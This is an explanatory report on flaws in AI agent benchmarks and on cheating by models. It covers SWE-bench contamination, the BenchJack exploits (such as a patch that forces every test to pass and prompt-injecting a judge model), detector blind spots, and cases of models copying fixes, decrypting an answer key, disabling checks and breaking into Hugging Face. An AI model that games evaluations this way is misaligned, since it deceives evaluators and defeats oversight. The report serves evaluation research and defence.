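*IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected score, which matches that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and is 0.1 points below GPT-5.1's. That is still remarkable for a 40-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. However, the same report shows that the model scored only 33.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests longer jobs on a computer's command line, compared with 54.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 47.6% for GPT-5.1.

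The rerun prevented copying, but the models may still have remembered fixes from training. IQuest had trained them partly on sequences of old code, change and new code from public projects, and SWE-bench tasks take the same form. Yang and colleagues describe filtering their training data for overlaps with common benchmarks, but such filters can miss a fix that someone has reworded or discussed elsewhere. Copying is easier to prevent than memorization. The set-up described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* deletes all history from after the bug report and blocks internet access.

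### SWE-bench Pro as a replacement

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its tasks are longer, and some would take a professional days. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set from 11 repositories, a held-out set from 12 more, and a commercial set from 18 startups' private codebases. Most published scores use the 731 public tasks, on which GPT-5 had the best early score, 23.3%. To avoid the problem of narrow tests, each task includes a list of requirements with details missing from the bug report. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found fewer and milder signs that they remembered them than with SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

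A day later, Jonathan Gabor (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, agreed that SWE-bench Verified was broken but urged people not to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Gabor had used Claude to audit 100 of its tasks. The sample was random rather than limited to tasks that models failed, so the audit could also find tests that were too easy to pass, and it found many. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one. Another test requires a wrong answer. It checks whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects "false", because the project's developers had made a mistake that they corrected only later. Gabor also objected that the lists of requirements often gave away far more of the gold patch than a model needed to pass.

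OpenAI came to agree with much of this view. On 8 July 2026 it published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of the whole public set, so OpenAI's estimate of "about 30%" has a different denominator from the 59.4% in its February audit.

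Some of the flaws also raise scores, while others lower them. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem engineers cited most often was tests that checked too little, which supports Gabor's complaint. Most of the other broken tasks have tests that reject correct work. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space but the hidden test expected two.

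If the tests for roughly a quarter of the tasks reject correct fixes, a model that works honestly should score about 75%, plus whatever it gains from lucky guesses. Yet the best score had reached 80.3% within eight months. Copying may explain part of the difference. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models were taking fixes from the projects' histories. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Its score fell sharply once the testers closed off the history and restricted internet access. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool, but the benchmark's developers have found much the same.

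### The repaired version

Those developers published their own repair in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied its answer from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Like IQuest's model, it could solve most of these tasks without copying, but the other 114 had inflated its score by more than 15 percentage points, compared with five for IQuest's model.

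Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks. When the instructions left out something that a test required, the engineers added it. A second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch then had to solve the task from the new text alone. When the tests were at fault, the team usually discarded the task. The team repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. The tasks repaired or dropped make up 480 of the 731, or 66%, but this figure measures something different from OpenAI's 30%. It includes 223 tasks for which the team changed only the files that control grading, for example to stop a test run from using too much memory.

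The new harness lets an agent connect only to the model that drives it and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. The old harness graded patches in the environment the agent had just used. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that this kind of weakness let the team's program get full marks on six benchmarks without solving a task.

Scores rose under these stricter conditions. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and even the weakest of the 11 systems tested, Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. Models of late 2026 can do nearly all of this work without looking up the answers. They may still solve some tasks from memory, which a closed network can't block. The repair may also have slightly favoured the top models, because the team looked for faulty tasks partly by studying the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Engineers did have to confirm each fault,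 however.

The benchmark can now barely separate the leading systems. Opus 5's 95% interval is 98.4% to 99.8%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which scored 99.1%, has an interval of 98.0% to 99.6%. Dan and colleagues also report scores on the 51 hardest tasks, where the systems range from 52.9% to 98.0%, though each task in that small set counts for almost two percentage points.

A competing repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revised 102 tasks and blocked a list of websites. Dan and colleagues note that when its developers blocked access to the leaked answers, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

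### Whether developers would accept the fixes

Even a flawless test shows only that the code behaves correctly in the cases it covers. The people who maintain a project also care whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features alone. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference by having four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches as they would any other contribution. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch.

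The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the gold patches, which the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently differ, and a project's standards can change. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests.

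Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, so the hidden tests had missed real errors. Yu and colleagues had also found such errors by adding tests. In other cases the maintainers objected only to the quality of the code. Those models had done the task as SWE-bench defines it, but the score does not measure the share of a developer's work that a model can take over.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

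METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, from 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This may be compatible with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct work. The patches METR reviewed may have been wrong, in which case fair tests would have rejected them too. OpenAI had also searched among the tasks most likely to have unfair tests.

Newer benchmarks are meant to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. The benchmark's criteria cover code quality and whether a maintainer would merge the code.

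## Berkeley's test of benchmarks with a program that solves nothing

One way to check a benchmark is to give it to a system that can't do the tasks. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets about 25%, so a score of 30% is little evidence of ability. This baseline is harder to predict for *agents*, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, so someone has to measure it by running a system with no ability.

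### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The evaluator mainly checks whether the database ends in the right state. A correct refusal changes nothing in the database, so an agent that never looks up the ticket or replies to the customer also passes. The do-nothing agent passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

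GPT-4o may have been more useful than the do-nothing agent, even though it scored 35% and the do-nothing agent scored 38%. The do-nothing agent passed only the 38% of requests that an agent should refuse. GPT-4o's passes might all have come from those same requests, in which case it completed none of the permitted ones, or all from the other 62%, in which case it completed 35/62, or 56%, of them. The overall score is the same in both cases, so the benchmark should report the two groups separately.

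Another trivial agent replied with the entire contents of the database. It got 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks, because for a few tasks the evaluator only checks whether the reply contains certain text. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could get 100% by replacing the tests with one that always passes. Zhu and colleagues also wrote extra tests for the kernels that Sakana AI had published, and found that KernelBench's checks had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

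Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from such cases. Its first part covers *task validity*, meaning that a system can do the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers *outcome validity*, meaning that the evaluator accepts the result if and only if the system did the task. The third covers what developers should report. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. One criterion is to publish a trivial agent's score. Only GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, met it, by including results from a search engine.

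The checklist also includes the opposite control, a solver that automatically gives correct solutions. If the solver fails, the benchmark is broken. OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a desktop computer, had no such solver. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks, lowering one leading agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points. A do-nothing agent would not have revealed this, because it fails working tasks too.

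### The results of April and May 2026

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, built a more aggressive control: a program that tries to get the highest possible score by exploiting the evaluator, without doing any of the tasks.

The team published two sets of results. The first, in an April 2026 blog post, covered eight benchmarks. Buntz reported that the program scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. In May, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) presented BenchJack, a tool that finds such exploits automatically, in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They ran it on ten benchmarks, found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine. The two sets overlap, but GAIA was only in the first. OSWorld was in both, and its score rose from 73% to 100%, presumably because BenchJack found better exploits.

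### How BenchJack builds an exploit

BenchJack directs a coding agent, in these experiments Claude Code, through three stages:

1. In *reconnaissance*, it reads the benchmark's code, finds the scoring functions and lists the tasks. It also maps every point at which something produced by the agent under test reaches the evaluator.
2. In the *flaw scan*, it looks for eight known classes of flaw, partly with standard code-scanning tools, and records which tasks each flaw affects.
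3. In *exploit construction*, it writes a program that games the benchmark and runs it. It then examines the tasks that still fail and revises the program until the score stops rising.

Anyone who can edit the scoring code can get any score, so Wang and colleagues set rules for a fair exploit. BenchJack has to start the benchmark in the official way and may not alter it beforehand. It has to use the benchmark's normal harness, or a minimal one, with a script that sends prepared replies in place of the model. The script may use only information a model could see and actions a model could take during a real test. The exploit also can't depend on a user setting up the benchmark incorrectly.

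Some of the exploits seem to stretch these rules. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses another model to judge some of the answers. BenchJack's script also received the requests meant for that judge and replied that the answers were correct. A model under test could do this only if it were also the judge, so the reported 100% is probably too high for an ordinary run. The exploit for MLE-bench, a machine-learning benchmark, downloads public data to reconstruct the hidden answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat.

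The exploit for SWE-bench Verified is more convincing because it submits a patch, as a model does in that test. The script submitted the same patch for all 500 tasks. The patch fixed no bugs and only added a short file that changed each test's reported result to a pass, and the evaluator accepted it every time.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived their eight classes from earlier cases of evaluator gaming, including IQuest-Coder-V1's copying of fixes.

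| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The evaluator runs its tests in the same environment in which the agent has been working |
| Answers shipped with the test | A file within the agent's reach contains the reference answers |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs part of the agent's answer as code |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer includes instructions to the model that judges it |
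| Weak string matching | A long list of possible answers passes because it contains the right one |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | An error during scoring doesn't count as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator reads the result from a file that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights that the task doesn't require |

Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output enabled the most exploits, because one such flaw often exposes every task in a benchmark. The total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how easy any given benchmark is to game, because many of the flaws affect a single task and some, such as unnecessary internet access, may be harmless unless another flaw accompanies them.

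Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which gives developers 30 items in seven groups. For example, developers should run the evaluator outside the agent's environment and keep crashed tasks in the total when they compute a score. They should also run a do-nothing agent on every task, since any task where it scores above zero is flawed. Under the last group of items, developers should attack their own benchmark before releasing it.

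Attacking a benchmark can reveal flaws that a review misses. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues assessed SWE-bench Verified with their own checklist. They criticised its tests and reporting, but found no vulnerabilities in its implementation and called the evaluation process secure. They also concluded that agents could not reach the answers in WebArena or MLE-bench, but BenchJack later obtained the answers in both.

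### Which benchmarks could be repaired

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack on the patched version. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones.

| Benchmark | Subject | Gameable tasks before patching | Gameable tasks after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Websites | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 100% | 8% |
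| AgentBench | Mixed | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | Computer networks | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then repeated the cycle of patching and attacking on the first four benchmarks. Within three rounds, the gameable share fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. AgentBench started at 33%, because the exploit worked only on its database tasks, although the paper's abstract describes all four as starting near 100%.

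A result of zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but a different attacker still might. A patch can also stop gaming by making a task impossible to pass. One of the OSWorld patches gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the machine that the agent controls, so an honest agent would fail those tasks too. A repaired benchmark should therefore be tested with a correct solution, which should pass, as well as with a program that does none of the work, which should fail.

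The patches' success depended mostly on whether the agent could alter the evidence that the evaluator reads. In FrontierSWE, the evaluator works in the same environment after the agent, so the agent can tamper with the software that the evaluator will use, including the software that a patch relies on to detect tampering. More patches don't solve this, because the agent can change them as well. The developers would have to move the evaluator to an environment that the agent can't reach.

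FrontierSWE's 100% after patching may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers couldn't obtain the original environments for most tasks and used minimal substitutes, in which some evaluation scripts stopped before the new protections started. But BenchJack could also get past the protections when they ran.

The two SWE-bench benchmarks show how much it helps to separate the evaluator from the agent. The repaired version of SWE-bench Pro interprets the test output outside the agent's environment, stops the agent from changing the evaluator's files, and blocks network access. It ended the first round at 23%, compared with 80% for SWE-bench Verified. All the tasks that remained gameable came from Python projects.

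MLE-bench takes its tasks from past competitions on the website Kaggle, and anyone can work out the hidden answers by matching the test items to Kaggle's public data. Moving the evaluator elsewhere would not prevent this. The developers would have to make the test items impossible to match, or use new data.

### Whether models used such exploits

The do-nothing agent and BenchJack reveal different kinds of weakness. τ-bench can reward a weak agent that never tried to game it, because the agent left the database unchanged. The exploits BenchJack found raise a score only if a system finds and uses them. BenchJack had the evaluator's code, instructions to game the test and repeated attempts, whereas a model in an ordinary test usually has only the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show leading models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that models might find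 them hard to create.

A little algebra makes the gap clearer. Suppose that every task in a benchmark is gameable, and that a model solves a share *a* of them honestly and games a share *g* of the rest. Its score is

S = a + (1 − a)g

A model could score 80% by solving 80% of the tasks and gaming none, by solving 60% and gaming half of the rest, or by solving none and gaming 80%. BenchJack shows that *g* could be as high as 1, but it doesn't measure *g* for any real model.

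Evidence suggests that *g* has often been small. NIST searched its own evaluation records and found successes due to cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The models had looked up answers or newer versions of the code, rather than tampering with the test results as BenchJack did.

The scores also make it unlikely that models were routinely using an exploit that works on every task. In early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, but a model that used BenchJack's exploit on every task would have scored 100%.

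A flawed benchmark can still rank systems sensibly. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their order, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Those repairs concerned faulty tasks, though, so the ranking might change more if only some agents were gaming the benchmark.

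This evidence shows that high scores on these ten benchmarks aren't necessarily fake, but *g* can also be large. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the baseline instructions, the models passed in 41.5% of runs but passed without cheating in only 26.1%. They therefore passed by cheating in about 15% of runs, roughly fifty times NIST's minimum for Cybench. The formula gives a *g* of about 21%.

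The models' real ability may have been higher than 26.1%, because they may have cheated on some tasks they could have solved, as IQuest-Coder-V1 did. Explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating, but eight models still cheated on tasks they passed.

The UK's AI Security Institute has also found cheating in cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. These rates count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised the scores. The institute treats them as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

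People can also game a benchmark, a case that BenchJack's rules excluded. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* lists several examples among the results that companies submitted, so at least some published scores were inflated. OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions in its agent and later apologised. QuantFlow uploaded the test files along with its agent, which the company said was an accident. ForgeCode's agent sometimes downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in its own instructions.

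A score doesn't show which of these situations produced it, so anyone who relies on it also needs evidence of how the system earned it. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run, has an AI agent check these runs for gaming, and gives a score of zero to any run that gamed the task. Transcripts also reveal differences in test conditions. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the agency learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while NIST had allowed it.

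The AI company Poolside checked its own scores for gaming. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that models could game the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used by looking up solutions in a project's history or on the web. Poolside removed the leaked history, checked its runs with a model and by hand, and found no significant gaming. This gives readers more reason to trust its scores than scores published without such checks. An outside review would be stronger evidence, though, and the automated check looked only for cheating strategies Poolside already knew about.

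Researchers can also measure gaming directly by giving models tasks that have no honest solution. On such tasks *a* is zero, so the score equals *g*. NIST describes a project in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These rates may overstate cheating on ordinary benchmarks, because models may cheat more when they can't pass honestly.

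## BrowseComp and the search of transcripts for cheating

Evaluators can cut a coding agent off from the internet, but not an agent whose job is to search the web. BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. According to InfoQ (2025), the question writers started with a fact and described it through several characteristics that each fit many things, which made the answer "hard to find but easy to verify". For example, a question whose answer is an obscure novel might mention only its author's earlier profession, the river in the last chapter and the year the publisher closed. Anyone who has the title can check all three quickly, but no single search leads to it. In 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved about half of the questions.

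A correct answer earns the same credit however the agent found it. If someone posts a question and its answer online, the page matches every clue in the question, so a search engine may rank it above the scattered pages the agent would otherwise have to combine.

### Contamination during the search

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI measured how often search agents come across such pages. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, they ran three of Perplexity's agents on three older benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA. Users had posted copies of these benchmarks, with answers, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in HLE, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one HLE transcript, an agent compared its own answer with the posted one and submitted the posted one.

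On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. The repeat also showed that Sonar Deep Research had benefited from leaks on GPQA, which the comparison with uncontaminated questions had not revealed.

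The 15% drop applies only to the contaminated questions. Sonar Pro had 84 of them among HLE's 2,500, so a 15-point drop on those would mean about 13 fewer correct answers and lower its overall score by about half a percentage point. *Background*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, cites the figure as a 15% drop in the models' performance without mentioning that it covers only the contaminated questions.

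The total effect is probably larger than half a point, because answers can also leak from other sites. When the researchers limited the agents to pages older than each benchmark, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell further below normal, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. The questions shouldn't require newer information, so some of the newer pages may have given answers away. But the date filter relied on incomplete records, so this result is only suggestive.

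Contamination also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

Han and colleagues recommended BrowseComp for testing search agents, since models can answer many questions in the older benchmarks without searching. Seven months later, Anthropic had to correct its BrowseComp scores because of leaked answers.

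### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported one BrowseComp score for a single agent and a higher one for a group of agents working under a coordinator. In March, it ran an improved cheating detector over the transcripts and lowered both scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the details.

| Set-up | First score | Solutions flagged by the new detector | What Anthropic did | Corrected score |
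|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 83.97% | 3 that the old detector had missed | Marked all 3 wrong | 83.73% |
| Several agents | 86.81% | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again; 8 were still correct | 86.57% |

Each score fell by three questions out of 1,266, or 0.24 percentage points, but the two corrections used different methods. Marking a flagged answer wrong assumes that the model would have failed without the leak. Running the question again tests that assumption, which was false for most of the 11. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score for several agents would have dropped to 85.94%. The choice of method can matter much more when cheating is common, which is why METR calculated its result for GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways.

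An agent can come across a leaked answer by accident while searching for the facts in a question. Opus 4.6 also acted more deliberately. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, reports that the model recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key.

Blocking the pages that contain answers deals with accidental leaks, but a model that is looking for the answer key may find another copy, so the evaluator has to keep every copy out of reach. The key can also affect the score much more than a page that discusses one question, because it can reveal all 1,266 answers. The correction changed the score so little because Opus 4.6 rarely used leaked answers, not because the weakness was small. Decrypting the answer key takes skill, but BrowseComp was built to measure a different skill.

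Anthropic guarded against leaks on HLE from the start. It blocked a list of websites, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript for signs of leaked answers, and had people check whatever the model flagged. A better detector later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Another solution is to replace the live web with a fixed set of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does this for questions taken from BrowseComp. For each question, the collection includes documents that people have confirmed support the answer and misleading documents that resemble them. Because the collection doesn't change, researchers can also repeat a test exactly. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, reports that BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

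A hundred thousand documents are far easier to search than the web. *CORE* also uses a version with about 553 million documents, from a collection that others built independently of the benchmark. It includes only questions for which the collection supports every step of the reasoning. With either version, a model can still recall an answer it saw in training.

### What CAISI found in its own transcripts

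CAISI, a part of NIST, searched its old test records for cheating and found it in a small share of runs. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into *solution contamination*, where a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and *grader gaming*, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. These correspond to contamination during a test and evaluator gaming, respectively.

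| Benchmark | Category | Example | Minimum share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | Finding a published walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | Reading a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Disabling a check that should have passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Grader gaming | Crashing a server by overloading it | 4.8% |

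Under CAISI's definition, a model cheats if its solution defeats the purpose of the task, whether or not it broke a stated rule or could have known the purpose. This definition suits a reviewer who wants to know what a score measures, but a model that cheats in this sense hasn't necessarily behaved badly.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. CAISI had run five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, or 1% of its tasks. In one, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 solved challenges by finding the answers online.

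In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a specific software vulnerability and prove it by causing some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Several models caused the effect without exploiting that vulnerability. They often found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem. The benchmark's developers have since released a version that closes several loopholes.

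Failed attempts were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess the secret text that solves a Cybench challenge, and no guess was right. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the evaluator restores the tests before grading. CAISI's rates are far below those of the UK's AI Security Institute partly because the institute also counts failed attempts. The institute's definition of cheating, quoted by CyberScoop, covers any shortcut that is "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules".

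### How CAISI reviews transcripts and closes loopholes

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used three language models to score each one, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes. Each model received the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, the run's original score and the intended solution. It then rated its confidence, from 1 to 10, that a given kind of cheating had occurred. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating, but they did not read every transcript the models had not flagged, so the reported rates are minimums.

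The team started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and used the false alarms to refine the reviewers' instructions. According to NIST, the reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. In cybersecurity challenges, the secret text can be hidden in many places, so a reviewer that doesn't know where it should be may mistake a legitimate solution for a shortcut.

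CAISI also changed the tests. It now runs coding tasks fully offline. In cybersecurity tasks, agents may install software and visit a list of approved sites, because they had often used the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation.

The rules for CVE-Bench also needed revision. The old instructions forbade looking up additional details of the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rules allow the source code but forbid published analyses of the vulnerability. They also count it as a failure if a model causes the required effect without exploiting the vulnerability. CAISI recommends enforcing such rules through transcript review or an automatic judge. Without enforcement, a model that follows the rules can score lower than an equally able model that ignores them.

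Finally, CAISI asks evaluators to publish transcripts, or at least their test settings and review methods. SWE-bench had published the transcripts behind its leaderboard, so when users discovered that agents could read later fixes in a project's history, they could check how much this had affected the results.

Restricting an agent's network access also protects outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions.

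### Answers supplied by the harness

A transcript can show no cheating by the model if the cheating happened before the model started work, as in two of the Terminal-Bench cases. ForgeCode's agent sometimes put a downloaded solution in the instruction file it wrote at the start of a run, and QuantFlow's agent came with the test files. Terminal-Bench rescored the affected ForgeCode runs, removed QuantFlow's agent from the leaderboard, and invited the company to submit it again.

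In such cases the fault lies with the developer's software, which put the answer in the instructions the model was meant to follow. In another harness, the same model might have worked out the answer or failed. A reviewer can run the model in a plain harness to see how much of the score remains.

The reviewer also needs a record that starts before the model's first action. Otherwise, the file that contained the answer may look like part of the task. Checking whether the model broke a rule would miss this, so it's better to check where each part of the answer came from.

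Some products don't show enough of what an agent did to tell whether it cheated. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of six medical benchmarks, ran its main experiments on Tongyi Deep Research partly because that agent shows its search queries, the pages it visits and its reasoning.

### False alarms and missed cases

Several groups have measured how well detectors work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. The researchers held back up to 30% of the tests for each problem and compared three ways to find cheating: the held-out tests, an alarm for edited test files, and a language model that read the problem and the final program.

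With GPT-5 as the judge, the false-alarm rate was about 1%. GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 cases that people had confirmed, or 16.7%, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 45%. It could also be higher than measured because people reviewed only 27 programs, mostly ones that some detector had flagged, so a trick that escaped every detector would not be among the 12.

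Both misses involved problems with an incorrect test. GPT-5 was judging the programs without the tests, so it treated a deliberately wrong answer, written to pass the test, as an honest mistake.

The held-out tests did worse. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these clearly cheated, and three used rules of thumb, such as always printing 0 for large inputs. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. Three other programs, all by Claude, used rules of thumb and passed every test, including the held-out ones. Held-out tests still take little effort, and on the problems with sound tests, no wrong program that cheated outright passed them all.

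Contest problems are short, which makes cheating easier to spot. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found model judges less reliable on SWE-bench. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on longer tasks, the judge also missed 16.7% of the cheating, but its false-alarm rate was 4.6%.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false accusations when cheating is rare. METR found that GPT-5 had cheated in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. At METR's error rates, 1,000 such runs would include 23 with cheating, of which the judge would catch 19. It would also flag about 45 of the 977 honest runs:

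19 / (19 + 45) ≈ 30%

So only about three flags in ten would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 66% would be. If an evaluator automatically scored every flagged run as zero, more honest runs than dishonest ones would lose their scores. Having people check the 64 flagged runs would prevent this with little work, but it would not find the four cases that the judge missed.

### Testing a detector with planted answers

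To measure properly how much cheating a detector misses, researchers need cases they already know about. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, created some by planting answers. Their detector looks for the source of each correct value in an agent's output. A value may come from code the agent ran, material it was given, or text it typed in directly, or it may have no source in the record. GPT-5.5 votes three times on unclear cases, and a run counts as gamed only if a majority agrees.

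The researchers applied the detector to 97 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. It flagged 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22 passes as gamed, compared with 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. People checked all 63 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, including those on tasks the models had not passed, and confirmed every one.

That is strong evidence against false alarms, but the planted answers exposed a blind spot. The researchers inserted correct values into runs that the detector had cleared:

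| How the planted value appeared | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| No code that the agent ran had produced it | 36 of 38 | 95% |
| Code that the agent ran had written it | 2 of 45 | 4% |

The detector treats a value as computed if it appears in a program's output, so an agent that puts a made-up number in a program and prints it will usually escape detection. The gamed rates are therefore minimums for this kind of cheating, and a model that hides invented values in code could have a lower gamed rate than one that types them openly. A gamed verdict means only that the detector couldn't trace the value to a calculation, which doesn't establish that the model meant to deceive.

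On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same detector flagged 4.5% to 12.1% of each model's tasks as gamed, and all 24 verdicts held up under human review. These tasks often require working code rather than particular values, so the detector has less to trace and cannot detect code written only to pass the tests. The researchers also compared five runs of each task and found a weakness in the scores that a search for cheating alone would have missed. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same model failed in at least one other run.

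### Agreement between reviewers

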